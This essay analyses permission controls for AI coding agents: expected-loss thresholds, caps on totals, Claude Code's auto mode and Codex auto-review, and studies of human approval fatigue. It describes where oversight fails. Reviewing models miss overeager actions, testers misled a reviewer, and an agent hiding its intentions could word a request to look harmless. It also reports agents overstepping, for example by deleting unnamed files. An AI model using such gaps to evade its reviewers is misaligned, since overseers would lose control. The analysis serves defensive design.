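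With *r* = 0.136, asking permission costs $1 and prevents $13.60 of expected loss, so it is better than allowing the action outright. But $86.40 of expected loss remains, so forbidding the action is better still unless it is worth more than about $87. With *r* = 0.89, only $11 of expected loss remains and the threshold falls to about $12. An action worth $50 should therefore be forbidden with the weaker reviewer and require permission with the better one.

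*V* is the value of having the agent perform the action, which can be much lower than the value of the action itself. If the shop needs to delete a database, a developer can do it in a few minutes, so letting the agent do it saves perhaps $10, which is below both thresholds. Letting the agent deploy a tested fix right away might save $150, which is above both. If one code edit in 100 is bad and costs $50 to repair, the expected loss is 50 cents per edit, so even a perfect reviewer isn't worth $1 per edit.

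Several assumptions hold this together, and some of them are doubtful.

The rule assumes that a reviewer never blocks a harmless action. If the weaker reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, and the shop loses their full value, then allowing is better than asking for any action worth more than about $252. Above that value, the wrong blocks lose more than the review saves by preventing harm. The rule also assumes that *r* is constant, but people tend to pay less attention as they see more prompts.

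It also treats each action separately, but one unreviewed mistake can become the starting point for the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) allows for this. If the agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review, the expected cost per action is

*T(a)* = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

where *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and *β* measures how strongly errors spread. When *h* is less than *c*, the cheapest share is (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), or 1 if that comes out higher. In the book's example, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should act alone 78% of the time. At 80% of the review cost, the share falls to 8%. The simpler rule would have waved all of these actions through, since each one costs less than its review.

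Finally, *L* has to include harm to outsiders and any effect on later actions. Suppose the agent switches off the better reviewer before 1,000 actions like the one above. Doing so causes no direct damage, but it adds about $89,000 to the expected loss and saves only $1,000 in review costs.

### Losses too large to average

Expected value makes sense for losses that the shop can absorb and that even out over time, but it works badly for a loss that would close the shop.

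Under the rule, the agent should ask permission for an action worth $150, given the same *p* and *L* and the better reviewer. The expected gain is about $138 per action. But over 1,000 such actions, there is about a 10% chance that at least one harmful action gets through. That would bankrupt a shop with $60,000 in the bank, even though the expected gain is positive.

The estimates are also least reliable for the largest losses. Even 3,000 deletions without an accident would only show, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below about 0.001, and only if conditions stay the same. Nobody at the shop could tell whether *p* is 0.0001 or 0.000001, but if the possible loss is $10 million, the expected loss is $1,000 in the first case and $10 in the second.

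*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) compares acting, asking and doing nothing by their expected utility, but also requires the probability of a loss above some threshold *H* to stay below a small number *ε*. The shop could set *H* at $50,000 and accept a 1% chance of such a loss over 1,000 actions. Each action could then have a probability of at most about 0.00001 of causing one. With the better reviewer, the probability is still 0.00011, eleven times that limit, so the shop should forbid the action however valuable it is, or find a way to make the loss smaller.

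### Limits on totals

One way to reduce the loss is to limit how much the agent can do in total. Suppose the shop lets its agent make refunds of up to $50 without approval. If the agent misreads a spreadsheet and refunds 2,000 orders overnight, the shop loses up to $100,000, although every refund was within the rules. With a limit of $1,000 a day, the harness adds up the refunds and refuses any that would take the total over the limit. The shop then loses at most $1,000 a day to this mistake, and it can set the limit without estimating *p*.

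The same method works for other quantities. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have saved most of Summer Yue's inbox. Limiting the rate of actions also gives people time to notice a problem. A limit on running time ends a task that has run for hours without progress, and it also limits some kinds of waste that nobody thought to count.

A total limit needs a counter that the agent can't reset. The counter should cover every agent that uses the same account and run by the day rather than by the session, since otherwise each new session would start from zero. The shop can use its own records to set the limit a little above the total for its busiest legitimate day.

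Rules that take an agent's earlier actions into account need not produce many more requests for approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs under different rules. One rule required approval for sending anything out after the agent had read data, unless the destination was on an approved list. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it produced 1,904 requests for approval, nine more than a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing. In the 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, it held that action for approval every time, while the simpler rule did so in 18. It held the other 11 only because it treated fetching a web page as a possible leak.

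### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Banks have used automatic limits of this kind for years, and a failure at Citigroup shows what each kind does. On 2 May 2022 a trader there meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), published their findings in 2024. No AI agent was involved, but the bank's software carried out or refused the trader's requests much as a harness handles an agent's tool calls.

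According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. A display that should have exposed the mistake had no price data and used a price of −1, so it showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

The system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss. The order set off 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks and the rest as soft. The trader dismissed all the soft ones without scrolling down. A last window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

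| Step | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stop | 58 | $248bn |
| Trader dismisses the warnings and sends | 291 | $196bn |
| Execution system rejects | 7 | $7bn |
| Execution system starts, then suspends | 242 | $163bn |
| Exchanges complete before the trader cancels | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The trader found the error and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after sending it. By then an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

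The soft blocks failed because the trader who had made the mistake also had to review the warnings, and still believed the order was for $58 million. The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order by value, but they checked each stock separately. The limit was $2 billion per stock, over 30 times the value of the whole basket the trader had intended. The orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed.

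A hard limit on the basket's total would have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had a $4 billion limit of this kind since 2013, but the bank never introduced it in Europe. The European desk had only a soft limit of $100 million on the total, and that morning it produced a warning that the total was unavailable because market data was missing. If a check can't calculate the figure it needs, it should refuse the action.

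Sales stayed at $1.4 billion mostly because the execution system was designed to spread the order over the day, and it suspended most of the individual orders as it went. One of its controls stopped trading in a share whose price had moved too far. Citigroup had loosened that control from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. According to the FCA, the 5% setting would have suspended more orders. Within two weeks of the incident, the bank had restored the control to 5%, cut the limit per share to $250 million and added the missing limit on the total.

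### Deny rules and hard denies in Claude Code

Claude Code allows some actions freely, requires approval for others and denies others outright. The December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes. Interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start by default in auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user. The September version of *Choose a permission mode* explains how each mode treats a command to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory.

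| Mode | What runs without asking the user | Deleting a critical folder |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly reading files | Asks |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands | Asks |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that the reviewing model approves | Asks, or sends it to the reviewing model |
| Auto | Everything that the reviewing model doesn't block | Sends it to the reviewing model |
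| Don't ask | Reading and tools approved in advance | Refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Asks |

Users can add their own rules. An ask rule forces a prompt even in auto and bypass modes, and a deny rule blocks matching tool calls in every mode. Anthropic points out that Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces these rules. Telling the agent "don't push" is weaker. The reviewing model will block pushes after reading that message, but compaction can remove it, as apparently happened to Yue's.

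Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divides the reviewing model's rules into hard denies and soft denies. A user can clear a soft deny by asking for the exact action, for example "force-push this branch", but can't clear a hard deny that way. The built-in hard deny covers sending data outside the user's trusted environment. The name "hard deny" is misleading because these rules are ordinary sentences that a model interprets, and they apply only while that model is reviewing. Anthropic acknowledges that a user can leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A deny rule, which is a separate category, is much closer to a hard limit in the strict sense because it still applies when the mode changes.

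Users can still switch off a good deal.

| Protection | Can the user remove it? |
|---|---|
| Deny rule set by an administrator | No |
| Deny or ask rule in the user's own settings | Yes, by editing the settings |
| Hard deny | Yes, by leaving auto mode |
| Built-in hard deny on sending data out | Also by writing a custom list that leaves out the default rules |
| Prompt before deleting a critical folder | Yes, in bypass mode |
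| Pause in auto mode after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | No, but approving the action resumes auto mode |

The September version of the documentation listed the prompt for critical folders among those that no mode skips, with no exception, but the December version includes an option to turn it off. Administrators can disable auto mode and bypass mode for a whole organisation. An organisation that needs a firm limit should therefore put it in a deny rule that only administrators can edit, and also restrict the rights of the account itself.

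By default, the reviewing model also blocks the agent from weakening the protections around it by disabling automatic checks on code, approving its own changes, editing the records of its sessions, or starting another agent that runs without approval or a sandbox.

### Objections to rigid limits

Hard limits stop useful work along with harmful work. The shop's agent might create a temporary database for a test and then be unable to remove it. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, CaMeL blocked about two in five legitimate calls.

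A narrower rule often solves this. Claude Code's reviewing model, for instance, lets the agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, and the shop could allow the same for temporary databases. The shop could also make deletion reversible by having "delete" move a database to storage for 30 days and leaving final deletion to a person. Waghmare and Sufi allow an action to be put in a lower class if the system saves the earlier state and confirms the saved copy before the action runs, but they don't allow this for disclosures.

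Approval rules are harder to apply in emergencies. Suppose the agent discovers at 3 a.m. that a page on the live site is showing customers' addresses. If every deployment needs approval, the page stays up until somebody wakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* has a separate criterion for this, which rules out approving each action when there is less time than a competent person needs for the review. The shop then has to choose in advance between automating the response and going without it. It can safely automate a response that is easy to reverse, such as taking the page offline, and keep the ban on deleting anything. A person with a separate account can still do what the agent can't. Some emergencies will still fall outside what the shop prepared for, and in those the limit will do harm by preventing the agent from responding.

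Citigroup loosened a limit in March 2020 in response to this sort of pressure. A limit designed for calm markets may well have stopped too many legitimate trades in turbulent ones. The change may have been reasonable at the time, but it had no end date and was still in force two years later.

The most practical objection to strict limits is that they drive people to remove all limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes developers who skip every permission check because they can't leave a long task running under the cautious default, which asked about every file edit and command. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The company published that figure while arguing for its new default, but it comes from the company's own usage data and is plausible.

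This objection is stronger against permission prompts than against prohibitions. A prompt interrupts the user every time, usually over something harmless, whereas a ban on deleting the production database doesn't affect the user until the agent tries to delete it. A company worried about bypassing should therefore first cut the prompts for reversible actions, and enforce its few hard limits where the bypass switch has no effect. It should also count how often each hard limit blocks something harmless, because its developers will find a reason to remove a ban that gets in the way every day.

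## Who should approve an action: a person or another model?

When a policy requires approval, the harness holds the tool call until a reviewer decides. The reviewer is usually the person using the agent, who sees an approval prompt with the proposed command and buttons, typically to allow it once, refuse it, or allow similar commands from now on. Since spring 2026, Claude Code and Codex have also been able to pass the decision to a reviewing model.

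The choice affects every action that the online shop marked "ask". A developer knows what the shop wants and can take responsibility for the result, but she has other work to do. A reviewing model doesn't get bored, but it has only the text that the harness gives it.

### Why people stop reading prompts

People who repeatedly see the same kind of prompt start approving it without reading it, which security researchers call approval fatigue. The problem is older than AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites earlier research showing that Android users paid little attention to permission screens and that people became less attentive to security warnings after repeated exposure.

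According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The 97% alone proves little about how carefully users review prompts, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The comparison with plans is more telling, since people evidently read them. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that she would notice a danger in one.

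Even an attentive reviewer may not have enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

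The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that how closely they checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, what could go wrong and how much time they had. The paper warns designers that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core weakness of human approval in their responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued in its response that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. All three companies sell agents, so they also have a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions.

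### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tried to measure the effect in a controlled study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of the reviewing model in auto mode on the same commands.

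| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Model allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the model caught 89.0%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%, because the testers blocked just 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the model allowed.

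Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed level. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so might differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to ordinary work. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and a developer would probably read more carefully if a command threatened her own database. Anthropic was also measuring its own product, and published the result a week before it started making auto mode the default on most plans. The article doesn't report how often the testers or the model wrongly blocked a command, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Still,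 people at work would have to catch more than six times as many of these commands as the testers did to match the model.

### Fewer prompts in plainer language

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three ways of deciding which actions to allow.

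| Who decides | People | Prompts per person | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks the person about the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope ones, over four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. They had only 18 prompts to read, and each described the action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. The two studies used very different actions, though, so the prompts can't account for all of the difference.

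The model in Yan's study correctly sent all seven out-of-scope actions to a person for approval, along with only three that the task required. People should therefore have refused seven of the ten requests, but they approved 46% of the out-of-scope actions.

Writing rules in advance didn't help, mainly because people put off the decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. "Never" would have been the best rule for private data, which the task didn't require, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. People felt about equally in control under all three arrangements.

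Some of these approvals were sensible. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as out of scope because nobody had asked for it. The experiment also involved no real money, and Yan recruited some of the rule writers after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. The main lesson is that a model can detect every out-of-scope action and still prevent only half of them if it escalates the final decision to a person.

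### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company replaced most of these prompts. Suppose the shop's developer asks the agent to tidy up the checkout code.

1. The harness first compares each tool call with an allowlist, a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files. It also checks the user's own permissions. It carries out matching calls at once, but while auto mode is on it ignores permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code.
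2. It carries out edits to files inside the project without review, because the developer can inspect and undo them through version control.
3. All other calls go to the reviewing model. They include shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. In its first stage, the model gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it doesn't flag the call, the harness carries it out.
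4. If it does flag the call, a second stage examines the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. The model checks the action against more than twenty rules on what to block, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for.

The agent can therefore edit the checkout code freely. If it then tries to put the new version on the live site, the reviewing model should block the call, because a request to tidy the code doesn't cover deploying it.

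The reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the conversation. The harness removes the agent's explanations because an agent can argue persuasively that an action is safe or that the user has already agreed to it. It also removes tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. The reviewing model did worse on a test of overstepping actions when Anthropic left both in. Removing the user's messages as well produced the lowest miss rate, but the model then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

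The reviewing model doesn't see the results of tools, so if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. The agent does read those results, so a separate check scans them first and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

After a block, the harness gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer way to continue the task without trying to get around the block. The agent usually finds one or asks the user directly for approval. After repeated blocks, the harness hands the decision to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A wrong block therefore usually means the agent has to make one more attempt.

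### How often auto mode is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic reported this system's accuracy on three sets of actions. The agent took the overeager actions in the second set to help, but they went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-block rate on 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
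| Miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage overturns about 19 of every 20 wrong blocks, but also some correct ones. Without this stage, the model would block 1 call in 12, and users would probably switch it off.

The 17% miss rate is the most important of these figures and the least certain. It is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test included only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

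In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but accepted too little as consent. For example, it may treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of code changes awaiting review) as permission to force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared branch. It may also treat approval of one action as approval of the next similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the model's instructions but found no change worth its side effects.

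Because vague requests are common, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode only on requests of this kind in an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They built their benchmark, AmPermBench, from 128 requests in which the goal is clear but the exact target, the extent or the risk is not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the requests cover four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling a job, restarting a service and clearing out old files. A Claude Opus model judged which of the agent's actions were safe, and people checked its judgments.

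The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of the 253 were edits inside the project, which never reach the reviewing model. But even among the 160 actions it did review, the model blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so a block was almost no evidence of whether an action was safe.

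Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict the 17%, because they made their requests ambiguous on purpose and ordinary requests usually aren't. They also tested the system as it was in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the reviewing model more information. But the test does show that auto mode is least reliable when the user hasn't said exactly what she wants. A user can reduce the risk by naming the branch, job or folder she means.

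### Judging a command by its effects

People and reviewing models share another weakness. They usually judge a command by its text, which may not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can remove only files that the program can regenerate in one project and remove the source code and its history in another.

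The Caper system first tries out each command in isolation, much as Tether does, but a reviewing model decides whether to allow it, instead of fixed rules. Caper switches the network off for the trial, then gives the model the user's request and a short report of the command's effects. If the model blocks the command, the agent receives the reason.

Caper was the most accurate system in the main comparison. On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems. On 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, the rate was 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others. Caper also blocked only 1.0% of harmless copies of those tasks, while reviewers that read only text tended to block both the dangerous and harmless versions. Predicting an action's effects instead of observing them reduced harm but did not reduce the blocking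 of harmless tasks.

The six systems included auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so the figures don't measure the product Anthropic sells. The researchers also built the second benchmark themselves and ran each task only once. If a command tries to send something out, the report shows only the attempted connection, with its destination and the files the command had read. That can be enough for the reviewing model to block the command before anything leaves. A report of the effects would probably help a human reviewer too.

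### Real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

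These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so the result could reverse if the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more often. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

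Evidence from customers is even weaker. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the reviewing model is useful. But at a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 25 tool calls would include a wrong block even if the agent never tried anything dangerous.

Two outside organisations tested auto mode, both in projects that Anthropic arranged and reported. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work during a two-week pilot. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewing model. Apollo then tested the strengthened model on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Of these, the model caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across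 all the attacks, including those Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each.

| Agent | Reviewing model on | No review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Anthropic's result of zero is very weak evidence about auto mode, because the models themselves resisted almost all of the attacks without it. More attacks would have succeeded against OpenAI's agent, and its reviewer stopped roughly 70% of those. Trajectory Labs tested both agents through its own browser connection, which lacked the protections that each company builds into its own. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a researcher later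 reported a working attack on auto mode, and Anthropic replied that the feature is a best effort and not a security guarantee.

### Auto-review in Codex

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent, in which Codex works freely inside a sandbox and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. The paper illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allows 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approves 713 of the other 720. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals. It stops and asks the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

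| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Most calls except reading, and editing inside the project | Requests that the sandbox or policy would otherwise send to a person |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of tools |
| Miss rate on overeager actions | 17% (real actions) | 9.7% (synthetic actions) |
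| Wrong-block rate | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

The companies measured their own products on different actions, so the miss rates don't show that Codex has the better reviewer. Anthropic's model missed far fewer synthetic cases than real ones. Trębacz and colleagues measured OpenAI's wrong-block rate against requests that users had approved, but tired users approve some things they shouldn't, so some of those blocks may have been right.

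The companies also made opposite choices about whether the reviewer sees the agent's explanations. OpenAI's reviewer sees them and can use them, along with tool results, to check where a file name or job number came from. This also exposes it to persuasive or hostile text. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that a model deliberately hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

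OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that a user can approve one recently refused action for a single retry. The reviewer takes this approval into account but may still refuse. If ordinary work triggers too many reviews, OpenAI advises users to add narrow permissions to the sandbox for particular folders and commands.

### Choosing "Always"

Many approval prompts also offer a standing permission, which a tired user has a reason to choose because it avoids later prompts. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this choice by asking 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data, participants decided whether the assistant should always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it.

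About 95% of participants chose "always share" at least once. (The paper also gives 82.8%, apparently for questions in which the assistant requested only what it needed.) They chose it less often for sensitive subjects, with 22.2% of requests about finance compared with 55.6% of those about entertainment. But only 3% never shared more than the task required, even though the researchers had asked them about privacy beforehand and included a warning with every decision. When participants wrongly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time.

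The researchers then built a model that predicts each person's choices from their earlier ones. Its predictions matched the person's own answers 85.1% of the time. A model that learns from people who share too much may therefore learn to do the same.

A standing permission can also cover more than the user has in mind. In September 2026, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the tech reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Mint reports that Robb later realised he had chosen "Always" when setting the permission. He had thought Muse would still ask him about offers. Meta said Muse had not breached its privacy controls, and that the company would make the prompt clearer.

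If Robb's account is right, Muse had permission for what it did, so better enforcement wouldn't have helped, though a clearer prompt might have. Yan suggests that software show users examples of what a rule will do before they choose it, and offer narrower rules, such as one that covers messages to a single recipient. Robb might have noticed the problem if the examples had included "accept an offer and send your address".

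### Matching the reviewer to the decision

A natural compromise is to have a model check every action and a person check the ones it flags. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 tool calls and 100 of them are dangerous. At the error rates Anthropic reported in March, the model would flag 83 of the dangerous calls and about 400 harmless ones. The person would get about 483 prompts, and roughly one in six would be dangerous. She would find it much easier to stay attentive than if almost every prompt were harmless.

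Yet if she approved 46% of the 83 dangerous calls that the model flagged, as people did with the out-of-scope actions in Yan's study, about 38 of them would run. With the 17 that the model missed, 55 out of 100 would run. She would probably be stricter with a dangerous command than with a lounge pass, but approving any correctly flagged call is worse than leaving the block in place. The model's block should therefore stand unless the user takes a deliberate step to lift it, as in Codex.

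Fixed rules suit decisions that come out the same way every time, and actions that could cause losses so large that even a 10% miss rate is unacceptable. Both reasons apply to the ban on deleting the shop's database. Rules also suit low-risk actions, such as running tests in a sandbox, where reviewing each call would waste time.

A reviewing model suits frequent decisions that depend on the task and where the shop can tolerate mistakes. It might check whether a command affects only files the developer mentioned, or whether a web request relates to the bug the agent is fixing. It does this best when the developer's request is specific and the harness can show it the command's effects. The shop should also cap the daily total of any payments, because the model will miss some bad ones.

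A person should still make the few decisions that depend on what somebody wants, or on who may accept a risk for others. No model can work out from a conversation whether the shop would rather delay a sale or launch it with a known fault. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given how Anthropic's testers performed, this advice is useful only if the review is very different from an ordinary permission prompt. Before a deployment, the shop could show the developer one request that lists the changed files, the test results and the effect on a sample order, and asks her to confirm the new prices.

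## Why do limits get loosened?

People loosen limits because the limits inconvenience them every day, and they rarely see what the limits prevent. A developer at the online shop loses a little time to every approval prompt. If a prompt stops the agent from wiping a folder, nothing goes wrong, so the day looks the same as one when no prompt was needed.

She can't learn much from her own experience. Suppose that switching the prompts off quadruples the risk, from one serious accident in 2,000 sessions to one in 500. Her chance of getting through the next 100 sessions without an accident is still 82%, compared with 95% with the prompts on. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance that the change was this dangerous, 100 sessions without an accident should lower her estimate only to 46%. A company with 1,000 developers like her would see about 200 accidents instead of 50 if each ran 100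 sessions, which is evidence that no single developer has.

### Two models of drift

Safety researchers described this process long before AI agents existed. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The business fails if work crosses the first, the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third. People keep trying small variations in how they do a job and soon find out which take less effort, while managers push for those that cost less. Both pressures move the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the safety boundary.

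Extra layers of protection don't stop this movement, and they can hide it. When a system has several defences, breaching one has no visible effect, so the defences tend to decay together. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Different people decided its design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable. Each was trying to save money or time, and none could see how the decisions combined. In the same way, a developer at the shop could turn off the approval prompts, relying on the sandbox to contain any mistake, while the administrator opens the sandbox's network, relying on the developer to approve every command.

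The American sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why people fail to notice such changes. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards. She developed it from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but the shuttle kept returning and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Each accepted flight became the standard for judging the next. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers advised against launching below 53°F, managers overruled them, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F. All seven crew members died. Vaughan had expected to find that managers broke the rules, but found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedure.

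Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three kinds of warning that NASA engineers misread. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one without. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. The rest became routine. Senior reviewers couldn't correct the engineers because they relied on them for information. The pattern recurred with foam that broke off the fuel tank, and in 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia. An agent that oversteps can produce the same kinds of warning. The first time it deletes files that nobody mentioned, the developer checks what they were, but by the tenth time she may regard such deletions as normal.

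Both accounts are based on disasters. Nobody investigates organisations that relaxed a rule and never had an accident, so neither account shows how often loosening leads to disaster. Neither proves that a particular change was a mistake.

### What individual users do

Users of coding agents have been loosening their settings quickly. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run shell commands without asking. Such a rule is harmless if it covers only one test command. But 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed something nearly equivalent, such as every Python program, since those can also delete files or contact other computers. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

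The 49.5% was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of that growth is expected, because standing permissions accumulate when developers are prompted for permissions they haven't given but not reminded of those they have. The total also combines new and long-time users, so the trend doesn't show how quickly any one person loosens their limits.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some may have been reasonable, since Anthropic accepts skipping permissions inside an isolated environment. The figure doesn't separate those sessions from ones on a developer's own machine.

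Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, shows a similar pattern. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report data from one week of interactive command-line sessions. An approval prompt appeared for 15.8% of tool calls, and users said yes to 97.1% of those prompts. They therefore refused about one in every 34 prompts, or one in every 218 tool calls, and many of those refusals probably had nothing to do with danger. In 13.4% of sessions, the user had started Kiro with trust-all-tools, a setting that removes the prompts.

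Giri and Raina describe how approval prompts pile up. A user who asked Kiro to fix a failing test had to approve the first test run, then the edit, then the second test run. Each prompt made sense by itself, but after answering enough of them, many people turned on trust-all-tools, which removed the important prompts along with the harmless ones. Amazon sells Kiro and published these figures to promote a replacement for the prompts, but the figures come from its own records, and the approval rate is almost the same as Anthropic's.

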